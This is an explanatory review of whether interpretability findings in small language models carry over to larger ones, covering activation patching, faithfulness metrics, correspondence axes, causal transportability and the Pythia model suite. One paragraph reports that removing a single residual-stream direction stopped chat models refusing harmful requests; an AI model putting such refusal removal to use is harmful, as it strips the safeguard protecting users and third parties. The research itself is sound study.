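# Testing whether an interpretability mechanism transfers across model scale

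## Circuits, features and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network computes its output by examining the network's activations and weights. Much of their work concerns language models. In a typical study, they name a handful of internal parts, state what each one computes, and support the account with experiments that alter those parts. Most of these accounts come from models that are small by current standards, and researchers have to test separately whether they hold for a model ten or a thousand times larger.

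The question goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks. It proposed "universality", the claim that analogous features and circuits (roughly, the same internal detectors with the same wiring between them) form across models and tasks. The essay described its evidence as anecdotal; for instance, curve detectors turned up in four image networks of different design. It noted that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same pictures without being the same feature, so a proper test would have to rule out mere correlation and then show the same weight structure between matching features in each model. It suggested that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features if universality held in its strongest form, but would have to study a few important models one at a time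 if it mostly failed. A later review, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), leans towards one-at-a-time study for the most advanced models because they differ in training data and design.

Transfer across scale matters in practice because finding circuits takes a lot of labor and compute. Tracing a circuit by hand means altering components one after another and following the effects back from the output, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as slow and difficult to scale. Automated search is faster but still takes a lot of compute. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) searched for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network) and left out the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models of the same family because of the compute required.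 *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses models from 117 million to 8 billion parameters, and detailed circuit work has mostly stayed within about that range.

One exception is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a case study of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The standard tools ran at that size and identified a small set of components behind the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers randomised the answer labels, their explanation of what those components do proved only partial. Barez, Wu and colleagues still describe mechanistic analysis as resource-intensive and often incomplete in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026). Yet the models people most want conclusions about can have hundreds of layers and up to trillions of parameters. If accounts from small models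 carry over, researchers can explore on a small model, which takes less compute, and only check the result on the large one.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since layers exchange information only through it. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, a layer does this:

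$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the end of the text into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. At each position $i$, a head computes weights $A_{ij}$, called its attention pattern, over the positions $j$ up to and including $i$. The head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each of these positions, forms the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream. Separate matrices produce the attention pattern, so researchers can check where a head copies from independently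 of what it copies.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies the same nonlinear function to each position's vector separately, so it moves no information between positions. The function uses a hidden layer of neurons that is typically four times as wide as the residual stream.

Making a model larger usually means more layers, a wider residual stream and more heads. GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 117 million parameter model from 2019 and the most studied model in the field, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The stream grows from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions in both. Growth therefore adds heads more than it enlarges them, and a particular head in a small model may not have exactly one counterpart in a large one. Several heads could share its function, or the function could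 sit at a different relative depth. The number of ways components in different layers might combine also rises steeply. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, lists this among the obstacles to analysing models above 70 billion parameters.

Larger models may also differ from smaller ones in design. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory. Across six models and three types of circuit, *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found that attention type was a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit was than parameter count. In the grouped-query models, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. Comparing a small model without grouped-query attention to a large one with it would therefore mix the effects of size and attention type.

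### Features and circuits

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents some property of the input, such as the text being in French. Barez and colleagues use a wider definition that also includes curved structures. They add the useful condition that changing a feature's strength should change the model's behaviour in a corresponding way.

Features seldom correspond to single neurons. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found that the network had a clean car detector in one layer but spread the car feature across neurons that mostly detected dogs in the next. They called this packing of features into shared neurons superposition. Researchers often try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are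 active at once.

The residual stream complicates comparisons between models. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 300th number in one model's stream therefore has no special relation to the 300th number in another's, even if the two models compute the same thing.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on some task. Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (or, at a finer grain, features). An edge runs from one node to a later one if the later node reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. It describes a mechanism, the internal computation behind the behaviour, but explaining that mechanism also requires working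 out what each node does.

### Two tasks that recur

Two small tasks appear throughout this literature, partly because even weak models can do them.

The indirect object identification task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model receives a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

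Wang and colleagues explained this with 26 of the model's 144 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then steer attention away from it, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Most of the other heads support these steps, but a few make the right answer less likely.

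Induction is the continuation of a repeated sequence. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the model should predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, test this on random tokens repeated in the same order, so that knowledge of ordinary text can't help. Very small models perform induction with two heads in different layers. One adds to each position a record of the token before it. The other, the induction head, uses these records to find the position after the earlier A, attends to it, and raises the logit of the token there. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two measurable behaviours on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that came next last time (prefix matching), and it makes that token more likely (copying). It is harder to determine how much such heads matter causally in large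 models.

The two tasks overlap. Wang and colleagues found induction heads inside the circuit for identifying indirect objects, where their output mainly marked the position of the duplicated name instead of predicting the next token. So a head can fit a definition drawn from one task and serve a different function in another.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, which is to replace the function that computes an internal variable with a constant and recompute everything downstream. Intervention methods differ in which constant they use.

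Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the component's average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of inputs determines what is removed. Every sentence in the indirect object task contains a duplicated name, so an average over such sentences would preserve the information that a name is duplicated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

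Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. When the researcher chooses that input to differ from the original in one particular respect, the technique is usually called activation patching. It needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that changes the answer. Tigges and colleagues pair the sentence about John and Mary with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".

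1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value.
4. Compare the new logit difference with those of the two unpatched runs, then repeat for the next component.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, puts patching results on a common scale by dividing (patched − corrupted) by (clean − corrupted). If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, the score is 2.1/7, or 0.3. This means that restoring that one component recovers 30% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

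Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If a behaviour requires two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect.

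Real models contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contributed little took over the copying. An ablation that barely changes the output is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused, and anyone who repeats an ablation in a larger model has to allow for backups there too.

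Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The pair about John and Mary swaps the giver and the receiver but keeps both names in the opening clause. Patching with this pair can show where the model represents who receives the drink, but it will miss components that only detect that the sentence is in English.

### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ask how much of the model's performance it accounts for. They leave the circuit intact, ablate everything else and measure the task again. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define faithfulness as

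$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the task measure, such as the logit difference. Its value is $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ when every component is ablated.

If a model has a logit difference of 3.5, which falls to 0.5 when every component is ablated and to 2.9 when only the circuit is left, then $f = (2.9 - 0.5)/(3.5 - 0.5) = 0.8$. The baseline of 0.5 is subtracted because a circuit that contributed nothing would still score 0.5, and its plain ratio to the full model's score would be 14%. The well-known figure of 87% for the indirect object circuit is a plain ratio, so it is not directly comparable with $f$. $f$ can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out heads that lower the logit difference can score higher than the full model.

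A circuit can have a high $f$ and still leave out relevant parts of the model, such as a backup route. Completeness tests for this by removing the circuit and keeping the rest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. If the model in the example still reached 0.8 without its circuit, completeness would be (0.8 − 0.5)/3, or 0.1.

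Circuit faithfulness scores depend heavily on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they re-tested published circuits under small variations, the scores often changed considerably. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser rule raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a circuit scores 0.9 in a small model and 0.6 in a large one, the gap is evidence of a difference between the models only if the ablation, the prompts and the rule for keeping connections were the same in both.

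## What it can mean for two networks to share a mechanism

If a researcher finds that head 6 of layer 4 in a small model carries out one step of a task, looking up head 6 of layer 4 in a larger model won't show whether that model has the same head. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so shuffling their order would leave the computation unchanged, and a head's number is only a label. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that head numbers don't reliably match even between two models with the same architecture and training data. The layer number is more informative because layers run in order, but layer 4 is late in a six-layer model and early in a 48-layer one. The researcher therefore has to define what counts as the same head before testing for it.

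### Five axes of correspondence

No two brains contain the same cells, but neuroscientists still compare cells across animals by their function, connections, timing and gene expression. Trott, a cognitive scientist, adapts this approach to language models and proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing their parts. The example claims below reword Trott's templates for induction heads. They illustrate the kind of claim each axis allows and are not findings.

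| Axis | Basis of comparison | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | "All of these models have heads that perform induction." |
| Positional | Its absolute or relative depth | "The induction heads sit about halfway through the layers in all of these models." |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | "The induction heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training in all of these models." |
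| Relational | How it interacts with other components | "In all of these models, the induction heads come one layer after heads that attend to the previous token." |
| Configurational | Where it lies in the space of weights or activations | "The induction heads occupy the same region of weight space in all of these models." |

Trott regards function as the minimal standard for a shared mechanism, and probably the only strictly necessary axis. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case, and disagreement is also informative, especially if it corresponds to a known difference between the models.

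Induction heads are similar across model sizes on most of these axes. Researchers have found heads that meet the functional definition in models of many sizes, usually at similar relative depths. The heads also form at similar points in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fitted a regression to the number of training updates before they appear, using models that included six from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Larger batches and longer contexts made the heads appear earlier, while model size had no significant effect. The paper concludes that timing is independent of size, but a non-significant coefficient is not enough by itself to support that conclusion.

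Trott counts induction heads as matching on the relational axis by definition, because an induction circuit consists of an induction head and a head that attends to the previous token. But in practice, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads only by their attention and copying. A head in a large model could meet that definition while getting its information from something other than a previous-token head, so a study across sizes would still have to check that the two heads are connected.

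Trott knows of no test of the configurational axis for induction heads, according to a footnote in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. This axis is also the hardest to apply across model sizes. Models of different widths have weight matrices of different shapes, so "the same region" is undefined without a map between the two spaces.

Components can also match in one respect but not another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, learns to interpret ambiguous words. Copies trained from different random starting points improved along very similar paths, but the layer that held the key heads varied. Trott likewise measured heads that attend to the previous token and found that when they formed was more consistent than where they formed.

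Induction heads may be unusually likely to recur across models. Trott notes that their function concerns tokens, the units the model operates on, and that it directly helps predict the next token. A mechanism that researchers define through a human concept, such as tracking which adjectives belong to which noun, has neither advantage, and it is harder to judge whether it will recur.

### Components, algorithms and effects

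The functional axis does not specify how finely to describe a function. Two networks could have matching components, run the same algorithm, or contain parts whose removal has the same effect on behaviour. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Two networks share a mechanism in the strictest sense when their components match, meaning that heads in one model pair off with heads in the other that have the same roles and the same connections to one another.

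An algorithm is a more abstract description. Geiger and colleagues treat it as a small causal model whose variables each stand for some part of the network, possibly a large and scattered one. For indirect object identification, one variable could be "the repeated name". Suppose four heads carry it in a small model and eleven in a large one. To test this in either model, the researcher patches all of those heads at once, replacing their outputs on a sentence that repeats John with their outputs on one that repeats Mary. If the heads carry the variable, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John". The share of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts measures how well it describes the network. Two networks of different sizes can both pass this test, each with its own assignment of heads to variables.

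The weakest claim is that the two models share an effect on behaviour, meaning that altering a part changes the output in the same way in both. This does not establish what the part computes.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, show how far components can vary while behaviour stays the same. They used swaps like the one above to find the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last token. A set counted as carrying the answer if swapping it switched the model to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Three models from one family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest and largest models each needed three heads and the 1.5 billion parameter model needed two, so the count did not rise steadily with size.

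A difference of one head means little. He and colleagues also tested five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their random starting point. When they raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others three. One model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. Part of this variation comes from the threshold itself, since a pair of heads that succeeds 95.1% of the time passes the test but would fail at 94.9%.

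Head counts like these don't show whether the algorithm differs, because two heads in one model and three in another could split up the same computation. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites earlier findings that similar algorithms recur across model sizes even though the components vary, and argues that requiring components to match exactly is too strict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines two interpretations as equivalent if and only if the networks that could implement them are equivalent.

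The same kind of head can also have different effects. For example, the induction heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit mostly don't predict the next token. Models also differ in how much their answers depend on a single head. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the most influential single head flipped 43% to 63% of answers in models with standard attention, but only 20% in models with grouped-query attention. That paper also describes features that models share but that have no causal effect on the answer.

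Two networks can behave identically while performing entirely different computations. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input after a fixed delay. They therefore can't be distinguished by any number of input-output trials at that delay. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials.

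### Stating the claim precisely

Words like "mechanism" and "circuit" can hide which kind of sameness a researcher means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a claim about a model's internals should name three things:

- The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly.
- The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim refers to, such as replacing a head's output with its average.
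- The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

The claim "The larger model also uses name mover heads" has no stated estimand, intervention or equivalence class. A better version would be "In both models, replacing the outputs of the name-copying heads with their average over sentences containing three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by at least half, averaged over this set of prompts." The estimand is the proportional drop in logit difference, and the intervention is mean ablation with a stated reference set. The equivalence class would include any other circuit that predicts the same drop, and more than one circuit can often account for the same result.

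A circuit can depend on the particular set of prompts used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built 32 variants of four tasks and searched for circuits separately on each. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another variant of the same task. For indirect object identification, this happened in all three models tested. So even a slight change of prompts between the small model and the large one could produce a failed match.

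Joshi and colleagues then sort claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

**Association** concerns which things occur together when nobody interferes with the model. A researcher might find a head in a 12 billion parameter model with the same attention pattern as an induction head in a 70 million parameter model. This supports the claim that the pattern exists at both sizes, but doesn't show that the larger model uses the head. Joshi and colleagues give a warning example from BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier could read parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, yet removing the information such classifiers use hardly affected how well BERT predicted words.

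**Intervention** concerns what happens when a researcher changes something. He et al. tested refusal this way in five chat models of different sizes, up to 7.6 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction in the residual stream that affected refusal when removed. The models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. So at each size tested, some single direction controls refusal on these requests. By Joshi et al.'s standard, this isn't enough to call it *the* refusal mechanism in any of the models, because other routes to refusal may exist, and it doesn't show that the direction controls refusal under new kinds of attack.

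**Counterfactual** claims concern what would have happened on one particular run. Suppose a small and a large model both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would each have answered "Rome" on that run if its activations halfway through had been those for the Colosseum? Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching alone can't answer this, because answering it requires a causal model that specifies what to hold fixed.

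That last point is open to dispute. A forward pass is deterministic, and Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's low-level variables with perfect precision. Rerunning the same prompt with the patched values therefore shows what the network would have output with those values. The demand for a further causal model seems right for the harder claim that the values represent the landmark's city and nothing else.

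In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred a claim's strength largely from its verbs, and they accept that a word like "encodes" may be a convention of the field.

### Transporting a finding to a new population

Applying a finding from a small model to a large one resembles using a trial in one city to set policy in another, a problem studied in statistics. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal finding transportable if researchers can compute it for the new population using experiments on the original population and only observational data from the new one.

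In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment $x$ on an outcome $y$ in each age group $z$. New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the distribution of outcomes in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $do(x)$ means the experimenter sets the treatment, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles and 50% in New York are older, the average effect is 16 points in Los Angeles and 20 in New York.

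The formula fails if $z$ is only a proxy. Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and skill has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers have the same ages but acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result carries over without adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, the result may not carry over unchanged. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researcher needs to know which causal process differs between the cities.

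Pearl and Bareinboim record this knowledge in a selection diagram, an ordinary causal diagram with an extra arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Leaving an arrow out means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. A set of rules called the do-calculus then determines whether the assumptions are enough to compute the effect. If every variable has an extra arrow, the experiments in the first population contribute nothing.

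That worst case is the natural starting point for two language models, because training sets each model's weights separately and any component might differ. Attention patterns and other signatures are like language skill in the example, because they are easy to observe in both models but may go with different underlying functions. A researcher who relies on a matching signature to carry an ablation result from a small model to a large one has to assume that the signature goes with the same function in both, which is the point in question.

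Showing that a small system is a good guide to a large one seems to require knowledge of the large one that would make the small one unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's proposed solution, which is to compare the systems only at the stages where an important difference is likely. For example, aflatoxins, a group of mould toxins, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not run the experiment on people, but they could compare how each species processes the toxin. Mice detoxify it very effectively at one stage, while rats and humans do not, so rats were the better guide to its effects in humans.

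A similar approach could work for language models. A researcher who has traced a whole circuit in a small model could intervene on only the one or two stages of the large model where a different algorithm would probably show up. This takes less compute than a full circuit search but requires access to the large model's activations. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a model available only through a text interface cannot support mechanistic claims.

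### Which models a claim is about

Transporting a finding also presupposes a population to transport it to, and it's not clear that one exists. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a representative sample of such instances would be, a question nobody has answered well. Companies and research groups built the available models for their own purposes, and most come without copies trained from other random starting points. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, find that much of the literature lacks something even more basic, a framework for deciding whether something counts as one language model or two.

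Trott argues that the field does aim at general claims, and that the lack of a representative sample of models makes generalisation hard to study but no less important. The sampling problem might seem to favour describing models one at a time, an approach Olah and colleagues considered, particularly if automated tools make each description easy to produce. But Trott argues that even with a circuit diagram for every model, researchers would need a theory of what makes two models alike to make sense of the collection.

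Trott advises starting with a narrow population, such as models of one architecture trained on the same data but with different sizes and random starting points. The Pythia models allow this, and Trott also suggests OLMo 2, another openly released family. Only the developmental axis requires copies of the model saved during training, so a study of depth or connections can be done without them.

This is a reasonable reply, but it limits what a successful study can claim. Finding a mechanism in every Pythia model from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters is evidence about models of those sizes trained with the Pythia recipe. Extending the claim to a commercial model with a different design and hundreds of billions of parameters requires a further argument about which of those differences affect the mechanism.

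## Model suites and what they hold constant

The kind of narrow population Trott recommends exists only if someone has trained it for that purpose. Companies usually want each model they release to perform as well as possible, so models of different sizes in a commercial family may also differ in training data, design or training method. A model suite is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. It doesn't isolate size completely, but it removes many other explanations for a difference between a small model and a large one.

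### Pythia

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is the suite that appears most often in this literature. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all eight models on the same English text, a public collection called the Pile, in the same order. Each training step used a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and training ran for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps.

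Because the order of the training data is fixed, any two Pythia models at the same step have processed the same text. Biderman and colleagues used this to study arithmetic. After step 65,000, the accuracy of models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training data. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation. Training data can't explain this difference because it was the same for all the models.

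Models in older families differ in more than size, so differences between them can't be attributed to scale alone. Researchers often treat the GPT-Neo models as a suite, but they differ in tokenizer, training code and data order. BLOOM's developers skipped some text when training became unstable, so its models were trained on slightly different data. In Pythia's first version, three sizes used batches twice as large as the rest, and the two largest models had a different learning rate schedule. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite and replaced the files in March 2023, but the old models remain available as "v0". It had also renamed the models that January (today's Pythia-160M used to be called 125M), so a study should record which version it used.

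One design choice matters to anyone bringing a circuit over from GPT-2. In the standard layer, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. In Pythia, at every size, attention and the MLP both read the same input:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

An MLP in Pythia therefore can't use the output of the attention heads in its own layer. A step from head to MLP that fits inside one GPT-2 layer needs two layers in Pythia, and this alone may shift the step's relative depth.

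Biderman and colleagues trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. This version has only 207 billion tokens, so training went through it about one and a half times.

### Size is several variables

EleutherAI later added two smaller models to the suite. According to the *Pythia-14M* model card, interpretability researchers had asked for a smaller model with the same training setup. The table combines figures from the model card with those of Biderman and colleagues. The head dimension is the residual stream width divided by the number of heads per layer. Non-embedding parameters exclude the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

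| Model | Non-embedding parameters | Layers | Stream width | Heads per layer | Head dimension | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.2 million | 6 | 128 | 4 | 32 | 24 |
| 31M | 4.7 million | 6 | 256 | 8 | 32 | 48 |
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 48 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 144 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 384 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 128 |
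| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1,440 |

Pythia-1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia-410M, but a third fewer layers and half as many heads per layer, each four times as wide. If a circuit uses six heads in the 410M model and two in the 1B model, the cause could be size, depth, or wider heads that can each do more. A plot against parameter count doesn't show these differences in architecture. The parameter count also depends on whether embeddings are included. From 70M to 12B, the total grows about 170-fold, while the non-embedding count, which Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses, grows about 600-fold.

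Some pairs of models allow much cleaner comparisons. The 31M and 70M models have the same depth, number of heads and learning rate, so they differ only in the widths of the residual stream, the heads and the MLPs. The same is true of 410M and 1.4B, and of 2.8B and 6.9B, except that the larger model in each pair had a lower learning rate. The 1B and 1.4B models have residual streams of the same width but differ in depth and heads. A study that includes these pairs can begin to separate the effects of depth and width.

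Models trained on the same number of tokens can also be at different stages of learning. At 300 billion tokens, the 12B model has seen about 25 tokens per parameter and the 70M model more than 4,000. Small models can get worse late in training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size they studied except 410M, out of five, and fell most in the smallest. If a mechanism looks weaker in a small model's final checkpoint, the researcher should check earlier ones before attributing the difference to size.

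### Seeds and the noise floor

The original suite has one training run per size and dataset. Biderman and colleagues considered adding more but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in compute. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of the five smallest sizes, from 14M to 410M, for a total of ten seeds per size and about 7,000 checkpoints.

The seed in these runs sets both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. The training code shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so models with different seeds see the same documents cut and combined differently. Six additional runs at 160M vary the initial weights and the data order separately. EleutherAI lists three in which only the initial weights differ from the original model, and van der Wal and colleagues list three in which only the data seed differs.

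Behaviour varies more between seeds than accuracy suggests. Nearly all seeds of a given size reached similar accuracy, but when van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers to multiple-choice science questions, agreement with the original model was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, settled at about 0.5. Two models can therefore have the same score while giving quite different answers, so an interpretability study that keeps only the prompts a model gets right will keep different prompts for each seed.

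Seeds give a study its noise floor, meaning the difference found between two models of the same size that differ only in seed. Let $d(a,b)$ be any measure of how much two models differ, such as the gap between the effects of the same ablation. With $k$ small models $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and $k$ large ones $l_1, \dots, l_k$, the researcher compares

$$\text{floor} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(s_i, s_j) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} d(s_i, l_j)$$

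and computes the floor for the large models as well. If the gap is no bigger than the two floors, a large model resembles a small one about as closely as models of one size resemble each other. Ten seeds give 45 pairs at each size, but these are not 45 independent observations, because every model appears in nine of them. Error bars should treat the model as the unit.

Suppose that ablating a set of heads lowers the logit difference by 60% on average in ten small models and 52% in ten large ones, with standard deviations of 8 and 7 points. Two small models picked at random would typically differ by about 9 points, so an 8-point gap between one small model and one large one would be unremarkable. With ten models of each size, the standard error of the gap is about 3.4 points, which makes the same gap reasonable evidence that the average effect declines with size. The mechanism could still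 be the same in the large models, with a somewhat smaller effect.

Two of the ten 410M models, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended up more than two standard deviations from the mean accuracy for their size. No other seed at any size did. Anyone who used one of those two as the only large model could easily have mistaken a failed run for an effect of scale. It seems best to report results with and without these two seeds.

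Pythia has no public repeat runs above 410M parameters from which to measure a noise floor. The closest substitute is the model trained on deduplicated text, but its data differ too. Researchers can assume that the noise floor measured at 410M also holds at 6.9 billion parameters, but 410M already had the least consistent training dynamics of the five sizes, even without the two outliers. van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public. They also mention ten public GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each, but those cover only 124 and 355 million parameters.

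### Previous-token heads across 36 models

Trott used the new seeds to ask how regularly one simple kind of attention head forms. A "1-back" head attends from each token to the one just before it. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. The models processed sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score was

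$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention that the head pays from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that gives the previous token 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention in a four-token sentence scores 0.8. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

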